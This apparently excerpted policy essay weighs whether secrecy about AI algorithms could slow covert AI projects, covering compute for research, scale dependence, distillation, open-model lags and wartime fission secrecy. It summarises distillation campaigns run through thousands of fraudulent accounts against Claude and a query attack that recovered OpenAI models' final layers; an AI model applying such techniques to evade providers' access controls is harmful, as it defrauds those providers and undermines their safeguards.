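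These numbers understate the computing power that research takes, for several reasons, most of which Barnett points out. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and the original paper on a method often leaves it to others to show that the method works at large scale. He also had no access to the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If failures multiplied the computing power needed by a hundred, the project with 500,000 chips would still need only nine days to work through the list, but the group with eight would need almost 15 centuries.

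Discovering new algorithms also takes more compute each year. Among innovations whose compute could be measured, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. That would exclude a group with 16 chips, but satellites may miss a single site with 10,000. Barnett thinks researchers with less compute would adapt by running smaller experiments, stopping poor ones early and looking for methods that suit small systems.

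He concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is an argument for restricting the declared projects' research as well as their chips. It also suggests that a covert project's *r*, the yearly gain from its own research, need not fall sharply because the project has few chips. However, the count covers only the hardware, not the time people took to think of the ideas.

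### What a small cluster gains

Whether a new method helps large and small projects equally depends on how it changes the relation between compute and capability. The authors of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describe that relation as a straight line:

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

A method that raises *b* increases capability by the same amount at every compute budget, while one that raises *k* makes the line steeper, so those with more compute gain more.

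Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for both effects in the history of language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to explain the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms had made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They first swapped a small transformer's modern components for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlapped. Including published estimates for better data, better ways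 of splitting text and one further architectural change, the total came to about 76-fold, so small models had gained far less than 22,000-fold.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million weights to 29 million, and fitted a curve to each family:

error above the minimum = *A* × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows and its advantage widens. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, which suggests that the later refinements help about equally at all sizes.

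The curves imply that, at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute of a notable model in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla rule contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else the team counted contributed 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, within a factor of seven of the estimate the team was trying to explain. The transformer switch and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total measured in logarithms. At 10¹⁶ operations, the team estimates a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than chips improved in a decade.

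Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the Chinchilla gain at any compute budget. It gives a factor of 1.2 for a run of 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at the 2023 level and about 46 at 10²⁵. The calculation assumes that developers would otherwise have followed the earlier guidance exactly, and nobody knows how many did.

The 88% figure is uncertain. The team ran its final experiments in three days on eight chips, and the 2023 level is about five orders of magnitude beyond the range in which they checked their fits. When they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, and a cruder method gave a far wider range. The two changes still made up most of the progress in every version. The team acknowledges that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, since few people have studied how to scale them.

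*Algorithmic progress in language models* provides contrary evidence. It analysed data on historical models instead of running new experiments, and found that changes in the exponents had contributed very little. Later opinion seems to have moved towards Gundlach and colleagues. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has so far mostly favoured large scales, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. The direct experiments seem to be the better evidence that scale dependence exists, though one change of architecture is a weak basis for estimating its size.

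### Cheap to discover, expensive to exploit

The transformer was among the advances on Barnett's list that took the least computing power to discover. In Gundlach's data, it accounts for most of the progress that appears only in large training runs. An advance that researchers discover on one machine can therefore help a project with thousands of machines far more than it helps a small one.

A small team might also fail to recognise such an advance. Gundlach and colleagues point out that scale-dependent methods can look unremarkable in small experiments, and that some might do worse there. A covert project could produce many candidates and have no way to identify the important ones without large experiments. If the declared projects published their large-scale results, the covert project could use those instead. A short report that a known method keeps working at large scale could help a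 covert project more than a paper on a new method.

But the "small" runs in these experiments use much less compute than any covert project would have. One H100 does 10¹⁶ operations in 25 seconds. The 16 chips that the MIRI draft lets people keep could complete a run at the 2023 level in just over three weeks and get the full 352-fold benefit of the transformer. Since every covert project already knows about transformers and the Chinchilla rule, scale dependence can protect an agreement only if the gains from future advances require more compute than the hidden chips can provide.

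A rough calculation shows how much protection scale dependence might give. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that the transformer's advantage grows with compute to the power 0.39. Suppose a future architecture improves on the transformer in the same way, and a covert project's training runs are 1/200 the size of the declared projects' runs. The covert project's efficiency gain would be about eight times smaller. If the new design made the declared projects 350 times as efficient, the covert project would still gain a factor of about 45, or two-thirds of the declared projects' gain on a log scale. If the declared projects gained a factor of ten, it would gain a factor of only 1.3. Scale dependence would therefore protect much better against moderate advances than against revolutionary ones.

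Neither study covers reinforcement learning or the other training that follows pretraining, where developers have made much of their recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that some of those methods also depend on scale, but they did not test them.

### A new paradigm from small experiments

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the decisive advance to take few resources to discover or use. He thinks a different kind of learning algorithm, not large language models, will lead to human-level AI. He expects researchers who experiment with toy models and share their results freely to lead its development. Once they have developed it, tens of thousands of actors around the world could probably train a superintelligence from scratch. His *Foom & Doom 1* defends something close to the old "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team with very little compute goes quickly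 from an unimpressive system to superintelligence.

Byrnes reasons from the human brain. He describes the cortex as a nearly uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a rather small genome to specify. The same design allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets, so he concludes that an algorithm capable of as much must exist. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the amount of computation the brain does is a good upper bound on what human-level AI needs. Byrnes guesses that the real requirement is "something like one consumer gaming GPU", even for training.

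If he is right, chip controls fail completely, scale dependence offers no protection, and a single published paper could give a private group everything it lacked. AI 2040 accepts part of this argument. It predicts that a new paradigm would go straight to covert projects and could not be taken back.

One commenter on the essay doubted that existing methods leave so much room for improvement. Several architectures built on different principles, such as Mamba and RWKV, have matched the transformer without clearly beating it. The commenter inferred that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader answered that the bottleneck might belong to the whole approach, in which case it isn't evidence about a different one. That answer seems right. The architectures are evidence against systems like today's yielding a breakthrough with few resources, but Byrnes expects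 the breakthrough to come from a different kind of system.

Other readers disputed the biology. One wrote that the brain's algorithm may not be simple, because parts of it may arise outside the genes as the brain develops. Neuroscientists have long searched for the algorithm without finding it, and another reader saw no strong reason to expect success within five or ten years. Byrnes expects quick progress once someone grasps the main idea, because neuroscientists have already written some 100,000 papers on the details.

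The falling cost of compute is a reason to take the next decade more seriously than the past. A commenter estimated that a human lifetime of brain activity takes very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, and that a training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Sixteen H100s could finish it in 18 months. Many more people can therefore try brain-scale experiments than before. Even so, the commenter did not think this argument alone justified a probability above about 25% for human-level AI within ten years.

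A member of the AI Futures Project replied to the same worry in the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, saying that radically better architectures that need far less compute than frontier systems have rarely appeared. People have thought about brain-like designs for years without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. The member saw no reason why the team's plan would speed up the search, though advances in neuroscience might. The team puts the chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and this estimate depends on such breakthroughs being rare.

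Breakthroughs have been rare, which is somewhat reassuring, but the record is short, and for most of it small groups could not run brain-scale experiments. Byrnes admits that highly profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly years after someone could have invented them, but he gives counterexamples, including Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

Less extreme breakthroughs would matter too. Arguing against the more explosive scenarios, a contributor to the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* expected better software alone to yield one to three orders of magnitude of improvement before further progress required new hardware. Three orders of magnitude would be more than enough for a covert project that is 200-fold behind to catch up, and two would leave it only a factor of two short.

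Rules for the frontier laboratories would not bind an academic with a few graphics cards, who might find the algorithm behind a new paradigm and publish it before anyone understood what it was. A government that took Byrnes's scenario seriously would therefore have to control small-scale research well outside the AI companies, or rely on the algorithm being harder to find than he thinks.

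## How AI methods spread today, and how fast

Academics who find a better learning algorithm normally publish it. The large American AI companies publish much less than they used to, yet other developers still match their models within months. Those developers can learn from papers, released models, new hires, answers they buy from a rival's product, what a product visibly does, and theft.

### Papers, code and released models

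A published method can spread quickly. In December 2024 Keller Jordan and several collaborators described an optimiser named Muon in a blog post, after using it to speed up the training of a model the size of GPT-2. Two months later Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published a version that worked for larger models. In July 2025, seven months after the blog post, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, trained with a further variant of Muon. A ban on publication could have prevented this only if it applied in both the United States and China and covered people who experiment on small models.

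A company that releases a model's weights reveals part of its method even without a paper. Running the weights requires code that matches the architecture, so outsiders can see how many layers the model has and how each one works. A technical report fills in some of what remains hidden, such as the training data, the training settings and the experiments that failed. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes an architecture similar to that of DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released that model's weights and a long report in December 2024. Moonshot could have copied most of the design from the weights and code alone, so a ban on spreading algorithms would have to cover released models as well as papers.

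### How American laboratories came to publish less

Google published the transformer in 2017 and let anyone build on it, including OpenAI, whose 2020 paper on GPT-3 still listed the size and shape of each model. In 2023 both companies restricted what they published. According to the Washington Post, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff in February that they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report but, citing competition and safety, withheld the model's size, architecture, data and training method.

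Google DeepMind has tightened its rules since then. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was holding back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months. It still releases the weights of small models such as Gemma 4, but not those of its flagship Gemini models. In August 2025, OpenAI similarly released two open-weight models and, two days later, the closed and more capable GPT-5. Epoch AI rates its estimate of the training compute for the larger open model as "confident" and its estimate for GPT-5 as "speculative". It lists no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026.

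Anthropic has never released the weights of its Claude models or described their architecture. It does publish long reports on the models' safety tests and research on what happens inside the models. Meta was the most open of the four companies, and its 2024 paper on Llama 3 described the training in detail. But it offered Muse Spark, its leading model of April 2026, only as a service.

The most detailed public accounts of how to train a model near the frontier now come from China. DeepSeek's report on V3 explains how the company saved memory, trained with 8-bit numbers and divided the work among its chips, and DeepSeek later published much of the software. Moonshot's reports cover its optimiser and its reinforcement learning. Neither company has released its training data. An American publication ban would not restrict these reports, though it might eventually make them less useful if the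 Chinese companies depend on American ideas.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can save a lot of compute. An early example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer weights. Training it took about 3% of the compute used to train its teacher.

A developer doesn't always need many answers from another company's model to train its own. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents carried by The Straits Times. The most valuable answers include the reasoning behind them, because the model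 being trained can then imitate the steps as well as the result. This is why American companies usually hide their models' raw reasoning.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese companies tried to get around such limits. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers against a rubric, which supplied scores for reinforcement learning. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

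The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's distillation figures. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and 12.1 million in two weeks to DeepSeek. Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. This also gave Moonshot realistic questions to train on. Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and to advance its research on architectures and training environments.

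Large libraries of training environments are hard to pass on in a paper, but a covert project with access to a capable commercial model can ask it to write new ones. Anthropic reports that some distillers wanted models to write tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. A commercial model can therefore replace some of the material that papers leave out, and it can also do some of the research.

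Anthropic sells Claude and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in presenting distillation as serious. But other companies have reported it too. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had evaded OpenAI's access limits to collect outputs, and Google documented similar attempts against Gemini. American developers may also learn from Chinese models this way. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

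A ban on publication would not prevent distillation, in which a model is trained on the answers of another model, the teacher, because companies sell those answers to customers. Stricter customer checks would help only partly, since distillers also buy logs of other people's conversations held through legitimate accounts. A covert project would have another reason to avoid opening accounts, since millions of queries might reveal it. But it could download an open-weight model and use it as the teacher on its own chips without anyone outside noticing.

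### New employees, visible behaviour and theft

Researchers who change employers bring know-how that no paper contains. In 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4, and made him chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. Meta's Muse Spark model, released the following April, scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, compared with 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at the time. It is impossible to say how much the new staff contributed to that result, because Meta also had an enormous supply of chips. California law voids most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A publication ban would not stop such moves either, and it would make them more valuable to the new employer.

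Companies also reveal information about their methods when they release products. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. It kept the details of the training secret, but announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and showed that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. Competitors then knew that the approach worked and had a rough idea of what to try. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls the first really capable open reasoning model.

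A customer can sometimes extract technical details directly. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, sent carefully chosen queries to two of OpenAI's older models and recovered the whole final layer of each for less than $20. The providers then changed their services to block the attack. The attack revealed the models' width but nothing about how OpenAI had trained them, so it leaked much less than the success of o1 did. A company could fully prevent either kind of leak only by keeping its best models off the market.

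Two thefts of AI technology are well documented. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files dealt mainly with AI chips and the software that runs large clusters of them. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Publication rules do not prevent theft, and because successful thefts of algorithms may never become public, these cases are weak evidence of how common such theft is.

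### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the open model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of comparisons using resampled test results. Under a stricter rule requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leading model's, the lag is six months. Epoch's estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

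For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index when it came out in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months before K2.6 came out, and GPT-5 had reached 150.0 more than eight months before.

Other measures give somewhat different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, on its release day, matched what GPT-5.4 had scored 3.4 months earlier. Measuring on release day tends to give a shorter lag than Epoch's daily average, which also counts the wait for the next open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

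Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would increase Epoch's four-month gap to seven or eight months. Private benchmarks could overstate the gap, because the people who run them often access Chinese models through outside providers that may run the models badly.

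The gap between China and the United States is similar to the gap between open and closed models, since most of the leading open models are now Chinese. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, Alibaba released a closed model, Qwen 3.6 Max, that scored slightly lower than K2.6. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Its estimate of the lag for open models over nearly the same period was shorter, probably in part because Meta's American Llama models were then among the best open ones.

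All these figures measure a lag in capability, and the lag in knowledge could be longer or shorter. A developer may know exactly how a rival built its model and trail only because it has fewer chips. Epoch's estimates imply that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. A developer may also match a rival's scores through distillation without learning the rival's methods.

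Delays before release also widen the gap. If a laboratory finds a method a year before releasing a model that uses it, a follower that matches the model four months after its release is 16 months behind the discovery. Epoch warns that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate probably understates the gap.

The lag is also weak evidence about the leak fraction. A roughly steady lag means that open developers have improved about as fast as closed ones, but they did so with growing numbers of chips and large research staffs, which a covert project would lack.

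### How fast the compute requirement falls

The commonly cited estimate that efficiency triples each year is based on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates are higher, partly because they include improvements in post-training and partly because they measure something different.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithms and data have recently improved about sixfold a year. It first measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone, using three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same methods at several sizes within each generation. It then subtracts the effect of compute from the progress of leading models and attributes the rest to better algorithms and data. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Tracking the most efficient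 models instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to ninefold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first demonstrates it. The author grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on a public index. For each score level, he fitted a trend line to the first model that reached it and every later model that did so with less compute. The estimated compute requirement fell 16-fold per year at the median level, and nearly 60-fold per year in a weighted average.

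| Source | What it estimates | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Progress of the most capable models, without distilled ones | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | One author's overall guess, including later training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an ability that already exists | 16- to 60-fold |

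Catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know some of the methods, and can train on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models where it can identify them, because its purpose is to measure what algorithms and data contribute in a model's own training run. MIRI's author includes them because a real follower would use distillation.

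The MIRI result is fragile, though. Its estimates for individual capability levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used an estimated tenth as much or less, but algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. In the discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a critic argued that Grok 3 and one large Llama model accounted for the whole result. The author removed both and still got a median of 16-fold a year and an average of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

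Two other objections stood: developers increasingly train for the tests, and reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use. Even so, the critic thought threefold was too low for catching up and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year. The author expected 20-fold, with an 80% interval from two to 200. A high rate supports MIRI's case for restricting research, so a sceptical reader's near agreement is useful evidence.

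How long a covert project takes to reach a given level depends heavily on the assumed rate. With 1/200 of the compute that developers used to reach that level, it would need 4.8 years at a threefold yearly gain, three years at sixfold, 1.9 at 16-fold and 1.3 at 60-fold. The two fastest rates already include whatever leaks to followers today, so reducing them again by the present leak fraction would count that effect twice. They also apply only if the project has access to strong models as teachers and to a research industry that keeps publishing.

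Distillation helps a project approach its teacher's abilities much more than it helps the project surpass them. A government that had secretly kept copies of its best models would have little need to catch up with them. To build something better, it would have to rely on slower kinds of progress, unless the declared projects kept selling improved models, as they do in the AI Futures Project's plan. Under MIRI's proposed halt, no better teachers would appear, so the 16- to 60-fold rate should not continue for long.

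### Copying or rediscovery

How much secrecy could slow followers depends on how much they copy. Some copying is certain because companies acknowledge it in their reports, as Moonshot did when it used DeepSeek's architecture. Anthropic's account records are also fairly direct evidence of distillation. But neither the reports nor the records show what these companies would have achieved without copying.

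DeepSeek's R1 is the best-studied test. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. It lists the American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but those three entries cannot show how DeepSeek made the originals.

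DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 paper in *Nature* that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the underlying model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. Within weeks of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley used a similar method to teach a small open model to solve number puzzles, without any answers from OpenAI's o1. Their experiment shows that the method works without copied reasoning, at least on a simple task, but it can't show what DeepSeek did. DeepSeek most likely rediscovered much of the method with the help of OpenAI's public hints and a large body of earlier papers.

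A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither the measured lags nor the test results show which view is right. A four-month lag is compatible with both, and open models' weaker results on private tests could come from either distillation or training for public tests.

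Stronger evidence would come from methods that a laboratory found and never published. If outsiders usually found the same methods within a year, even perfect secrecy would delay their spread only briefly. The laboratories could check this by comparing their internal records with later papers from elsewhere, but none has released such a comparison.

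## What earlier attempts to withhold scientific results achieved

Nuclear physicists, government cryptographers, virologists and, in 2019, OpenAI all withheld results that somebody considered dangerous. For the older secrets, historians can compare what insiders knew with what outsiders later found. Each case raises the questions of whether withholding the result delayed anyone, whether it leaked or others found it independently, whether rivals learned anything from the silence, and what was lost through secrecy.

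### Szilard's appeal in 1939

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had worried for five years about a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. If uranium released enough neutrons, a bomb might be possible, and Szilard did not want German physicists to read about it.

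*Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 paper by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs Szilard's campaign from letters, cables and interviews. Under Szilard's plan, authors would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date so that nobody lost credit but would delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with his colleagues. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington supported the plan. Niels Bohr joined, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

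Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join Szilard's proposed pact to keep fission results secret. The team had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons in March 1939. Szilard had written to Joliot in February, but only to say that a cable might follow, and when none came for weeks the French assumed he had dropped the idea. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. He also feared that losing priority would cost him the money to develop nuclear power. In his cable, he cited an American news report that seemed to show the secret was already out, but the report described a different and harmless kind of neutron emission. The American government's official history of 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in an American physics journal.

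On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart thinks Szilard had very nearly succeeded in getting such results withheld.

It is less clear how long a successful pact would have delayed the German project. The Columbia group had independently found the neutrons by mid-March, within days of the French publication, and estimated that each fission released about two. Fermi and the French believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question, but according to Weart no third group was doing a similar experiment. The experiment required ingenuity and a powerful source of radioactivity, and the importance of the neutrons had not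 been obvious. The pact might therefore have delayed the German project until a German group made its own measurement, and nobody can say how long that would have taken.

### The American review committee

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a few others to do the same. He also suggested paying young physicists who withheld papers, because they were giving up a chance to build their reputations, but the government committee he approached did nothing.

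In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Leo Szilard a paper arguing that ordinary uranium, placed in a reactor, would turn into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and the paper described the easiest route to a bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication. But on 15 June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had not noticed the connection with bombs, published an experiment that showed the main step in the process.

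The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review system. Journal editors sent possibly sensitive papers to Breit, who circulated them among a subcommittee of six and told the editors which ones to hold. Authors kept their original dates and could expect to publish eventually. Participation was voluntary. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement very successful in preventing publication, though it notes that most of the physicists soon joined war work and had few papers to submit. Later that year Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley produced plutonium and did not publish the details until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

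By then the central idea was already public. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that German scientists read the McMillan and Abelson paper and learned from it that the new element forms. Anyone who knew the published theory of fission could infer that the element would work as bomb material. Because plutonium comes from the common form of uranium rather than the rare one, the discovery potentially increased the supply of bomb material more than a hundredfold.

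The Germans made almost no use of this. They had no working cyclotron, the machine physicists then needed to make the first samples of plutonium, and nobody in the project had worked out how a bomb would function. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had done that in Birmingham over a few days in early 1940, in a secret memorandum showing that fast neutrons could explode a small mass of nearly pure uranium-235. According to the 2026 article, the German physicists could have done the same calculation but never did. That is some evidence that secrecy helped, since publishing the memorandum would presumably have prompted them to try.

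### Whether the graphite measurement mattered

The campaign's most famous success was keeping a result about graphite unpublished. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia work, persuaded him to comply.

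The Germans chose heavy water over graphite as a moderator and never obtained enough of it. For decades historians blamed this choice on a faulty measurement by Walther Bothe in Heidelberg. By this account, the unpublished American figure would have corrected him, and Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Bruce Cameron Reed's *Piles of piles* (2020) also attributes the rejection of graphite to Bothe's error.

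Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and recalculated the results. Bothe measured the diffusion length *L*, a measure of how far slow neutrons travel in the material before it absorbs them, and used the formula

absorption = 1 / (3 × *N*² × scattering × *L*²)

where *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume and "scattering" measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons. Physicists on both sides used a scattering value about a fifth too low, so both overestimated absorption. Bothe's figure for his graphite was 9.2 millibarns, a unit for the chance that a nucleus absorbs a neutron. The corrected figure is 7.7. Fermi's graphites, corrected in the same way, came out between 4.1 and 5.5, and pure carbon at about 3.2. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8.

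Bothe was badly wrong about pure carbon, whose neutron absorption he put at 7.5, but right about the material he had. German graphite contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any graphite Fermi considered. The American figure would have given the Germans reason to suspect impurities. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected the boron anyway by April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. In its review of February 1942, the army acknowledged the boron and concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans solved the problem with unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had ended in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind.

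Popp and colleagues agree that heavy water was the right choice for Germany. Reed is one of the three authors, so he has evidently changed his mind. Their chronology is inconsistent, because they date the decision to May 1940 but say it rested on Bothe's measurement, made in January 1941. The newer interpretation is still better supported than the old one, because it uses recalculated measurements and a documented shortage, while the old one relied heavily on what Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, said after the war. Withholding the graphite figure probably delayed Germany very little. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a study by Katja Grace that reached a compatible view of Szilard's efforts as a whole. She thought they had probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have made little difference.

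The secrecy also hurt the Allies. British physicists and the French exiles who joined them still considered carbon an unlikely moderator, and Weart thinks Fermi's unpublished result could have redirected them. The result was also unreliable. A repeat of the experiment in 1942 gave a value more than 60% higher, and Park and colleagues argue that Fermi's low 1940 figure came from errors in the experiment's design. Outside physicists could not have caught any such errors because they never saw the paper.

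### What the missing papers told Moscow

In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flyorov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own. In early 1942 he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes a recollection that the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery helped convince Soviet scientists that a bomb was under way.

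Flyorov's inference is the best-known example of a rival learning from silence, but it may not have changed the outcome. Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself. Soviet intelligence already had the MAUD report, a British study that concluded a bomb was feasible. Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that a spy had sent it to Moscow by October 1941. Officials did nothing with it for months, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. The silence, which scientists could check for themselves, may have helped make the stolen report believable, though neither account shows that it did.

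Soviet physicists had also made progress from open sources. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. They relied on a paper about critical mass that Peierls had published before he and Frisch wrote their memorandum. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it. The paper helped the Soviet physicists because they were working on the right question. German physicists could have used it too, but did not.

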